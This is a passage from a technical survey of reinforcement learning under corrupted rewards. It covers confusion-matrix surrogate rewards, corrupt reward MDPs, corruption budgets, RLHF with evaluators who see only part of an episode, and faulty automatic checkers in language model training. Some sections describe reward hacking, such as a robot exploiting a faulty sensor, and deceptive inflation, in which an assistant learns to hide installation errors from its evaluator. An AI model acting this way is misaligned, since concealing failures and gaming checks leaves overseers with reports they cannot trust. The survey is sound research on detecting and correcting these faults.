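var[r̃] + var[γV(s′)] to var[r̃]/N + var[γV(s′)],

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

Romoff and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, using a neural network for R̂ and PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They measured the gain over the better of two baselines, as a percentage of that baseline's lead over random behaviour. The average gain was 29% with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 176% with 0.4, though most of the latter came from one robot, HalfCheetah. Without noise, the estimator made results about 8% worse, because the agent had to learn an extra function that brought no benefit. In the Atari game Breakout, with noise of 0.4, the agent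 scored 210 with the estimator and at most 11 without it.

They also replaced rewards with zeros at random, which has the same effect as treating lost rewards as zeros. On the robots, the estimator gave a clear average gain only when at least 90% of the rewards were zeroed.

An estimator of this kind converges to the average observed reward. If the noise shifts that average, the estimator reduces variance, but the agent still learns the wrong reward.

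### The confusion matrix and the surrogate reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) studies noise that shifts the average reward. The true reward takes one of M values, R_0 to R_{M−1}, and the agent may observe a different one. A confusion matrix C holds the error rates. Its entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing R_k when the true reward is R_j. The basic model uses the same matrix for every state and action.

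Take rewards of 0 and 1, a false positive rate (FP) of 0.1 and a false negative rate (FN) of 0.3:

| True reward | Chance of observing 0 | Chance of observing 1 | Average observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The learner can correct the bias by replacing each observed value with a surrogate reward. It needs one number, r̂₀, to use whenever it observes 0, and another, r̂₁, to use whenever it observes 1. They must average to the true reward in both rows of the matrix:

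0.9 r̂₀ + 0.1 r̂₁ = 0

0.3 r̂₀ + 0.7 r̂₁ = 1

The solution is r̂₁ = 1.5 and r̂₀ = −1/6. Neither is a possible reward, but their expected value is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3/6 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9/6 = 0 when it is 0. The bridge function for hidden rewards works the same way.

With M values there are M such equations. In matrix form they read C r̂ = R, where R lists the possible rewards and r̂ their surrogates, so r̂ = C⁻¹R whenever C has an inverse. In the binary case the determinant of C is

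(1 − FP)(1 − FN) − FP × FN = 1 − FP − FN = J,

and multiplying the inverse by R = (0, 1) gives

r̂₀ = −FP/J and r̂₁ = (1 − FP)/J.

The formula r̂ = (r̃ − FP)/J covers both values, and the surrogate it gives is unbiased. If the true reward is 1, the observed reward averages 1 − FN, so the surrogate averages (1 − FN − FP)/J = 1. If the true reward is 0, the observed reward averages FP, so the surrogate averages 0. Any other pair of reward values can be shifted and rescaled to 0 and 1, so the same correction applies.

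In the example, J is 0.6. If J is 0, the learner observes a 1 equally often whether the true reward is 0 or 1, so no correction exists. If J is negative, the learner is more likely to observe a 1 when the true reward is 0 than when it is 1, but the formula still works if the learner knows the rates. For example, if the channel reports the wrong value 90% of the time, J is −0.8, and the formula converts an observed 1 to −0.125 and an observed 0 to 1.125.

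Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration. The standard proof still applies because the surrogates have the correct mean and bounded variance. The same correction is useful in language model training, where automatic checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones.

### When the correction matters

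In the binary case the average observed reward is FP + J × r, or 0.1 + 0.6r in the example. If J is positive, it rises linearly with the true reward r. When every episode has H steps, a policy with expected return G has an expected observed return of H × FP + J × G. The first term is the same for all policies and the second preserves their order, so a learner that doesn't correct for the errors will still find the best policy, given enough data. The same holds for endless discounted tasks, where the constant term is FP/(1 − γ).

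Like any constant added to every reward, the offset from these errors can change the ranking of policies if episodes differ in length. Suppose an agent receives a true reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. One policy reaches the goal in 5 steps, for a true return of 1. Another wanders for 50 steps until the episode times out, for a true return of 0. With the error rates from before, the direct policy's observed return averages 4 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.1, while the wandering policy's averages 50 × 0.1 = 5.

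The wandering policy looks better because each extra step is another chance of a false positive. Its observed return exceeds the direct policy's 1.1 once it lasts more than 11 steps. Discounting does not always correct the ranking. With γ = 0.9, the observed returns are about 0.80 for the direct policy and 0.99 for the wandering one. False negatives alone would not reverse the ranking in this task, since with FP = 0 the observed returns would average 0.7 for the direct policy and 0 for the wandering one.

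Surrogate rewards restore the true averages of 1 and 0. Another remedy is to make all episodes the same length. If the direct agent stayed at the goal until step 50 and kept receiving noisy zeros, its observed return would average 49 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 5.6, which is more than 5. This remedy does not require the learner to know the error rates, only that J is positive and the same everywhere.

With more than two reward values, noise can change the ranking even when episodes have a fixed length, because the average observed reward need not be a linear function of the true one. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 10, and the channel transmits 0 and 10 correctly but changes half of the 1s to 10. An action that always earns 1 then has an average observed reward of 5.5. It looks better than an action that earns 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, which has a true and observed average of 5.

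### Estimating the matrix

The learner often does not know the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated observations, assuming that each state and action has a single fixed true reward:

1. Record the rewards observed for each state and action.
2. Take the most frequent observed value as the true reward for that state and action.
3. Pool all pairs with the same presumed true reward and count how often each value was observed. These shares form a row of the estimated matrix.
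4. Invert the matrix, use the resulting surrogates in the learning update, and repeat as more observations arrive.

For example, suppose the learner tries three actions 100 times each and observes a reward of 1 on 72, 9 and 11 of those tries. It takes the majority value for each action and concludes that the true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the other two. The estimated false negative rate is 28/100 = 0.28 and the false positive rate is (9 + 11)/200 = 0.1. The learner then replaces an observed 1 with 1.45 and an observed 0 with −0.16, close to the correct 1.5 and −0.17. It could have used the majority values directly for these three actions. The matrix is useful for actions the learner has tried only a few times, because it can correct their rewards using error rates estimated from other actions.

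This procedure works only if rewards are fixed. If an action earns 1 on 70% of attempts and its rewards are observed without error, it produces the same data as if it always earned 1 and had a false negative rate of 0.3. The true average reward is 0.7 in the first case and 1 in the second, and no amount of data from that action can distinguish the two cases.

Majority voting also assumes that the true value is the one observed most often. For binary rewards, both error rates must therefore be below one half, which makes J positive. This rules out the reversed channel, where J is −1, in Everitt and colleagues' pair of indistinguishable worlds.

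Error rates can also change over time. In a small test problem, Wang and colleagues changed them three times during training, and the estimates adapted because the learner kept only recent observations.

### The variance cost

The surrogate reward equals the true reward on average but varies more than the observed reward. For a fixed true reward and an equal error rate e in both directions, its variance is e(1 − e)/J², where J = 1 − 2e. The last column shows how many observations of one action are needed for the average surrogate reward to have a standard error of 0.1.

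| Error rate | J | Observed 1 becomes | Observed 0 becomes | Variance | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 | 14 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 | 131 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 3 | −2 | 6.00 | 600 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.75 | 2,475 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 624.75 | 62,475 |

The errors in the channel, not the correction, increase the number of observations needed. Dividing by J scales the noise and the difference in reward between good and bad actions by the same factor, so a learner that uses the uncorrected rewards in a fixed-length task needs just as many observations to tell two actions apart.

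Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples needed by a version of Q-learning that can sample any state and action on request. Reward errors multiply this bound by 1/det(C)², which is 1/J² for binary rewards, or about 2.8 when J is 0.6. With more than two reward values, the bound can be very loose. For example, if there are 17 reward levels and the channel swaps the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, each with probability 0.3, then the determinant is 0.4⁸. The bound therefore grows by a factor of about 2.3 million, even though each pair of levels is a binary channel with J = 0.4, for which the factor would be 6.25.

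The learner can reduce the variance by using a weighted average of the observed and surrogate rewards, though this adds some bias. It can also average the surrogates, as Romoff and colleagues do with rewards.

### Results on control tasks and Atari games

CartPole is a simple control task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step until the pole tips too far or 200 steps have passed, so the highest possible score is 200. Wang and colleagues added errors that turned some of these rewards into −1, and compared five learning algorithms with and without the correction. The table gives average scores for two of them.

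| Error rate | Algorithm | Uncorrected | Known matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Q-learning | 170.0 | 165.8 | 181.9 |
| 0.1 | DQN | 187.2 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| 0.3 | Q-learning | 134.9 | 149.3 | 161.1 |
| 0.3 | DQN | 173.4 | 175.3 | 186.7 |
| 0.7 | Q-learning | 56.6 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
| 0.7 | DQN | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |

Episode length explains the pattern well. At an error rate of 0.3, the observed reward averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step, so longer episodes still have a higher total on average. At 0.7 it averages −0.4, so an agent maximizing observed reward should let the pole fall as soon as possible. Averaging the observed rewards did not prevent this. At that error rate, DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, scored only 15.6 with averaging alone, compared with 195.9 when it averaged estimated surrogates.

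The good scores with an estimated matrix at an error rate of 0.7 are puzzling, because the most frequent observation is then −1 and majority voting should pick the wrong true reward. The published estimation rule cannot explain the result on its own. The scores at 0.1 and 0.3 do not have this problem, but the improvements there are smaller.

In Pendulum, where the agent has to keep a pendulum upright, the rewards are continuous, so Wang and colleagues divided their range into 17 intervals and treated each as one value. With an error rate of 0.7, correcting the rewards with a known matrix improved the average score of one algorithm, NAF, from −7.35 to −2.26, where 0 is best.

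They also trained PPO on five Atari games. At a noise level of 0.3, correction with an estimated matrix raised the combined score by 81%. Most of the gain came from Carnival, where the score rose from 920 to 4,094. The Phoenix score hardly changed, and the Seaquest score fell from 409 to 262. Correction with a known matrix improved the scores in all five games and raised the combined score by 120%. At a noise level of 0.7, the combined gain was 757%, partly because the uncorrected scores were very low. If both error rates are 0.7, J is −0.4, and bad play earns higher observed rewards on average.

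Policies trained on corrected rewards sometimes did better than policies trained on true rewards, and estimated matrices sometimes gave better results than known ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining noise encourages exploration, but they trained only three policies for most settings, so chance may explain some of these differences.

### Recovering rewards without the matrix

The surrogate method replaces every observed 0 with the same number, wherever it occurred, so it does not use the fact that similar situations tend to have similar rewards. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) trains a neural network, the reward critic, to use this information. This method does not require a known matrix, and it works with continuous rewards.

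Their noise model divides the range of rewards into equal intervals. An error moves a reward to another interval but keeps its position within the interval. With three intervals of length 1 between 0 and 3, a true reward of 0.4 can appear as 0.4, 1.4 or 2.4. A confusion matrix gives the probabilities of these moves. The model can approximate other kinds of noise in the same range to within one interval length.

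The critic takes the state, action and next state as input and predicts how likely the observed reward is to fall in each interval. The method treats the most likely interval as the true one and shifts the observed reward into it. Suppose a true reward of 0.4 is observed as 0.4 with probability 0.6, as 1.4 with probability 0.1 and as 2.4 with probability 0.3. An estimator like that of Romoff and colleagues would learn the average observed reward, 1.1. The critic predicts that the interval containing 0.4 is the most likely, so the method corrects an observed 2.4 to 2.4 − 2 = 0.4, the true reward.

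This removes the need to know the matrix but adds two other requirements. For each combination of state, action and next state, the interval containing the true reward must be the one observed most often, as in majority voting. The true reward must also be fixed for that combination. If a move really earns 10 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, the critic will treat every 10 as an error and estimate the move's reward as 0 instead of its average of 3.33.

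The critic's training loss weights observations more heavily the further they lie from the predicted interval, up to twice the normal weight. This is meant to keep the critic from ignoring rare high rewards when the agent first starts to earn them. On HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,127 with this weighting and 852 without it.

The basic method, DRC, requires the range of rewards and the number of intervals as inputs. A general version, GDRC, estimates both. It takes the range from recent observations. To estimate the number of intervals, it trains several critics with different numbers and finds where the loss levels off. A critic with too few intervals merges rewards that the noise had separated, which makes the observations easier to predict and lowers the loss. The loss therefore rises as the number of intervals increases, then levels off near the correct number.

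Chen and colleagues tested both versions with PPO in 48 settings, which combined the four robots that Romoff and colleagues had used, three choices for the number of intervals, and four noise levels. They trained 50 agents per setting and counted a method as winning or tying if its return was at least 95% of the best return.

| Comparison | New method wins or ties | Best baseline wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
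| DRC against methods that include a surrogate with the true matrix | 44 of 48 | 11 of 48 |
| GDRC against methods that need no prior knowledge | 44 of 48 | 12 of 48 |

The estimator of Romoff and colleagues was the best baseline in both rows. The surrogate method did worse than uncorrected PPO on two of the robots, even though it had the true matrix. This is weak evidence against surrogate rewards in general, because Chen and colleagues left the method's scaling factor, which strongly affects performance, at 1 for these robots. They point out that tuning it would require the true rewards.

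The noise in all 48 settings also followed the critic's noise model. With Gaussian noise and two kinds of uniform noise, GDRC won or tied in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the estimator did so in 7. Without noise, GDRC, the estimator and plain PPO performed about equally well on most of the robots.

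## Errors tied to particular states or to what an evaluator can see

Repetition lets a learner deal with random errors, but not with an error that is the same every time. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Every visit gives the maximum reward, so further visits only make the robot more certain of a wrong value.

### The corrupt reward MDP

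Their model, the corrupt reward MDP, is the tuple ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩. It contains states, actions, a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, transition probabilities, the true reward function Ṙ, and a corruption function C. In state s the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In the shower, where the sensor fails, C_s turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1. Where the sensor works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. Unlike a confusion matrix, C can differ from state to state, and it produces the same error on every visit to a given state. The agent doesn't know C.

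If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, an agent can learn nothing about the true rewards from the observed ones. The proof of this "No Free Lunch" theorem extends the two-state example from the first section. Take any world with true reward Ṙ and corruption C. A second world has true reward 1 − Ṙ(s) and corruption function C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), which undoes the reversal and then applies C. The observed reward in the second world is C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), the same as in the first.

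As in the two-state example, any policy's true returns in the two worlds add up to t over t steps, so a policy that earns G in the original earns t − G in the mirror. Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns that any policy can earn in the original. The policy that earns m there is the best one in the mirror, where it earns t − m. The regrets are

M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.

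The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. If the original world is the one where M − m is largest, that difference is the greatest regret any policy could have in any world, and every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half of it. The robot is therefore no safer if it avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

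### Limited corruption and Bayesian agents

The agent needs some restriction on C, so Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states. They assume that some states are safe, such as a laboratory with carefully checked sensors, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. Assuming instead that observed rewards are always close to true ones would exclude the shower example, where the observed reward is at its maximum in a worthless state.

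The next negative result also assumes an easy environment. The agent can reach every state and stay in it, and good states are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

Even when the number of corrupt states is limited, an agent that reasons about corruption can fail badly. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises expected true reward. Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state it considers best, say the one showing 1. That state could really be worth 0.1 and the one showing 0.1 could be worth 1, since this requires only two corrupt states. The agent would then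 lose 0.9 per step forever. With n risky states showing 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n. An agent that maximises observed reward has the same worst case.

This result concerns the worst world the assumptions allow. A Bayesian agent whose initial probabilities are accurate still does as well as possible on average. It fails when the state it prefers is the corrupt one. This is less of a coincidence than it may seem, because corruption can attract the agent by raising the observed reward, as it does in the shower and the boat race.

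### Feedback about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt reward. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, decoupled feedback, in which an agent in state s sees a randomly chosen state s′ and either a reward R̂_s(s′) for it or a blank. For example, a robot in the kitchen can ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. The error in the reported reward then depends on where the agent is when it gets the report.

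Suppose there are two states with possible rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one state is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives the same report that the first is worth 0 and the second 1. The report must be right, because it could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent sees only the reward of the state it is in. If it sees 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1).

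If the two reports had disagreed, the agent could not have told which was wrong. The general theorem therefore requires the agent to be able to observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, enough for a majority vote to be always correct. The agent can then learn every true reward in finite expected time, and the average regret of the Bayesian agent falls to zero. The theorem shows that learning is possible but not that it is fast, since its time bound includes the factor |A|^(2D), where |A| is the number of actions and D is the longest expected travel time between two states by the best route. With four actions and D = 10, this factor is about 10¹².

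The vote works only if errors at different places are not all the same. A person who wrongly thinks showering is useful, for example, will say so in every room. Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the argument to faulty sensors. For such faults, they expect the condition to hold when a person carefully evaluates situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, or when the agent learns values from stories, which can describe any state from almost anywhere. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because an action gives information only about states the supervisor could soon reach.

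### Random choice among high-reward states

When the agent has no second source of feedback, it can reduce the damage by not seeking the highest observed reward. A quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

In an easy environment with |S| states, at least (1 − δ)|S| are on the list. At most q of them are corrupt, so the agent picks a good one with probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|) and then earns at least δ per step. A higher threshold means better rewards but a shorter list, on which the corrupt states weigh more. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the average regret per step to

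1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

With one corrupt state in 1,000, δ is about 0.97 and the limit is about 0.06, while the Bayesian agent's worst case is close to 1. Random choice helps because, in the worst case, the corrupt states are where a predictable agent will go. If corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing randomly would bring no benefit.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles had 0.1. Softmax Q-learning chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. The table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row follows from the definition of the quantilising agent, which should pick each goal tile and the corrupt tile equally often.

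| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Expected from the definition | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better with two or four goals, though a run that happened to pick the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. With one goal, no tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds produce the same list and should give the same result. But the true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.05 as δ rose, which the definition does not explain.

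In most tasks, the agent can't collect a high reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues also define a version that chooses among policies earning their rewards in different states. This version has to evaluate every possible policy first, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### Corrupt states that stand out

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that true rewards change gradually from state to state and that corrupt ones stand out. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states may differ by no more than that distance. The algorithm measures how badly each state violates this rule, flags states starting with the worst violations, and stops when the remaining states are consistent. It then replaces each flagged reward with the lowest value the rule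 allows, given the rewards of the unflagged states.

In one of their grids, the true reward rises from 6 to 10 towards a goal in one corner, and two other corners show a reward of 11 although their true reward is 6. A cell one step from such a corner is worth 7. A difference of 4 over a distance of 1 breaks the rule, so the algorithm flags the corner. The lowest value the rule allows next to a 7 is 6, which is the corner's true reward.

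PPO trained on the observed rewards went to a corrupt corner and earned a true return of 48. With the correction, it earned 64, as much as an agent trained on true rewards, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes. The guarantee requires an optimal policy that avoids all corrupt states. In a second grid that violated this condition, the method still earned 64 but needed 2.1 times as many episodes.

The mirror world's reward, 1 − Ṙ, changes just as gradually as Ṙ, so assuming gradual change would not be enough to rule it out. The method works because it also assumes that at least one state is uncorrupted and that corrupt states break the rule of gradual change more often or more severely than the others. It would miss a fault that inflates rewards gradually across a whole region.

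### A budget for corruption

A different line of research limits the total amount of corruption instead of the number of corrupt states. An adversary may alter feedback in any round, and C now stands for the sum of the sizes of these alterations. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study MDPs with T episodes and returns between 0 and 1, in which the adversary can change both rewards and transition probabilities. They prove a regret bound of order

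min{1/Δ, √T} + C,

where Δ is the difference in expected return between the best and second-best policies. The formula omits logarithmic factors and the size of the MDP.

The learner doesn't need to know C. It runs several versions of a robust algorithm, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and picks one at random for each episode. A version designed for little corruption learns faster, but its guarantee fails if there is more. The learner can compare the versions' results to find and drop those designed for too little corruption.

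Earlier bounds grew much faster with C. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), the first work to handle an unknown amount of corruption in this setting, gave a bound of order (1 + C)√T + C² when Δ is small. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) reduced this to √T + C². For a million episodes and C = 2,000, both expressions exceed a million, so neither bound guarantees anything, while √T + C is 3,000.

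No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to the adversary's corruption budget, C. Suppose arm A always gives 0.5, and arm B gives 1 in one world and 0 in another. The adversary spends its budget making B appear to give 0.5 in both worlds for the first 2C rounds, so the learner can't tell the worlds apart. Over these rounds, each pull of A loses 0.5 in the first world and each pull of B loses 0.5 in the second. The losses in the two worlds therefore add up to C, and at least one of them is C/2 or more.

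Budgets suit occasional interference, such as fake clicks or ratings. They do not help in the shower example, because a fault present in every episode makes the budget C, and therefore the regret bound, grow in proportion to T.

The regret that corruption adds also depends on when the adversary acts. A weak adversary fixes its alterations before the learner draws an action, while a strong one sees the action first. Suppose one of d arms gives 1 and the others give 0. A strong adversary can hide the good arm's reward the first C times the learner pulls it and leave the other arms' rewards unchanged. The learner then sees only zeros until it has tried the good arm more than C times. Since it doesn't know which arm that is, it has to try all of them about that often, which adds regret of order dC.

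Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, match this added regret in a harder problem. Each of K actions is a list of d numbers, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights that may change every round. Algorithms for this problem usually divide an observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. If that probability is 1%, altering the reward by 1 shifts the estimate by as much as 100, and a strong adversary can save its budget for such rounds. Di and Gu limit how far a single observation can shift the estimates and obtain regret of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound had √(d³T) as its first term. Their learner must know C in advance, and the extension to infinitely many actions takes too much computation to be practical.

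### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

When a person supplies the feedback, errors can depend on what that person believes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it.

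Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such errors in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two episodes, a program finds a return function that explains the choices, and the agent learns to maximise it. Let s⃗ be the sequence of states in an episode, G(s⃗) its true return and o⃗ the part that the evaluator observes. The evaluator's belief B(s⃗ | o⃗) is the probability they assign to each state sequence after observing o⃗. They value the episode at its expected return under this belief,

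(B·G)(o⃗) = Σ B(s⃗ | o⃗) G(s⃗),

and are more likely to choose the episode with the higher value.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. It therefore treats the evaluator's estimate as the return of the actual episode and learns G_obs(s⃗) = (B·G)(o⃗), where o⃗ is what the evaluator sees when s⃗ happens. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π and J_obs(π) its average apparent return. If Ē⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return and Ē⁻ the average underestimate, then

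J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimate and its apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its underestimate and its true return are both lower, which means that it gives up true return to reduce the evaluator's underestimate. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

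Suppose RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not maximise apparent return. The selected policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so by the equation its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be higher. At least one of two things must therefore be true of the selected policy: its Ē⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its Ē⁻ is lower, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where each state always produces the same observation.

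Their main example is a software assistant that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. Installing the driver gives a reward of 1, installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, but hiding a failure lowers the reward by a further 1. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log shows the driver but not CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the driver or hidden a failure. The table shows the returns for two combinations of the chance that the CUDA installation succeeds and the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure.

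| After installing the driver | True return (success 50%, suspicion 50%) | Apparent return | True return (success 10%, suspicion 90%) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the evaluator values the ambiguous log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore has an apparent return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, and RLHF selects it, which is an example of deceptive inflation. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this here, because showing errors looks better once the evaluator gives the −5 outcome a probability above 5/6.

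Suspicion causes the opposite fault in the second case. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, but to a suspicious evaluator, stopping looks like a hidden failure. RLHF therefore selects a policy of attempting a CUDA installation that will probably fail, because the visible attempt proves that the assistant hid nothing. No level of suspicion would make RLHF select the right policy, because trying CUDA with errors hidden produces either a visible success or the same log as stopping, so it always looks better than stopping.

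The error arises partly because the evaluator's belief does not change when the policy does. If the evaluator knew exactly which policy the assistant followed and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. For example, an evaluator who knew that the assistant always tries CUDA with errors hidden would recognise a log without CUDA as a failure.

### Return functions that fit the same feedback

Could RLHF avoid these faults if the program knew what the evaluator sees and believes? It could then look for a return function that explains the choices given that belief. Lang and colleagues determine how much remains unknown even with unlimited comparisons. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each state sequence. A return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices as the true G if and only if

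G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The constant c does not affect which policy is best. G′ is a change in returns that does not affect the evaluator's choices. It is in ker B, which means that it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation sequence, and in im Γ, which means that some set of state rewards could produce it. If only G′ = 0 satisfies both conditions, the comparisons identify the return function up to the constant.

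In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command to hide errors. Suppose the evaluator considers both cases equally likely. Each success is really worth 10, but the evaluator would make the same choices if success were worth −90 without the command and 110 with it, because the average is still 10. A program that adopted −90 and 110 would train the assistant to hide errors, even if it modeled the evaluator's belief perfectly. More comparisons of such logs cannot correct this, because the evaluator would have to see something that distinguishes the two successes.

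Identifiability can return even when some logs remain ambiguous. In the second example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for it. Errors always appear in the log, but a successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default, so it looks the same as stopping after Python. All other logs are unambiguous. Since returns are sums of state rewards, the program can calculate the return for stopping after Python from three visible cases:

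stop after Python = (Python, then NumPy fails) + (stop at once) − (NumPy fails without Python).

It then calculates the return for the silent success from the evaluator's average for the ambiguous log. This works only if a failed NumPy installation is equally bad with and without Python. If the returns were not sums of this kind, the ambiguity would remain.

Lang and colleagues tested two settings of each example with a simulated evaluator. Standard RLHF never found the optimal policy. The version given the evaluator's exact belief found it in both NumPy settings and one of the two CUDA settings, though they attribute the CUDA success to luck because the returns were still ambiguous. These problems were tiny. When the ambiguity is zero, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief cause only proportionally small errors in the inferred returns, but learning a real person's belief about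 every possible state sequence would still be unrealistic.

Lang and Forré therefore replace state sequences with features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball. The true return is a weighted sum of the features present, and the evaluator's score is the same sum over the features they believe are present. Suppose an evaluator gives 5 to a clip they believe shows a grasp without a fast movement, and 4 to a clip they believe shows both. A grasp is then worth 5 and a fast movement −1. The program needs the evaluator's beliefs to calculate these weights, but the beliefs don't have to be true, so the weights would be the same even if the hand never touched the ball.

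If the evaluator believes that two features are either both present or both absent in every clip, the scores determine only the features' combined value. This ambiguity is harmless if the features also always occur together in reality. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the evaluator's beliefs about different observations can reproduce every combination of features possible in the environment. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete.

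The designer does not have to know the evaluator's actual features. A different set is enough if a linear formula translates it into the evaluator's features and gives the right belief for every observation, and if the resulting model is also complete. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet, because a larger set of features is more likely to include what the evaluator cares about but leaves more values for the feedback to determine. Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal representations of large AI models, but they have not tested this.

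## Faulty automatic checkers in language model training

Language model developers now rely heavily on automatic checks to train reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The check covers only the finished answer, not the steps that led to it. It can also reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. A checker that compares text may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2, and a program with a bug can pass every test.

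### Scoring answers against their group

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

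Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the checker mistakenly rejects one of the correct answers, that answer's advantage becomes −0.38 and training makes it less likely. The other correct answer's advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

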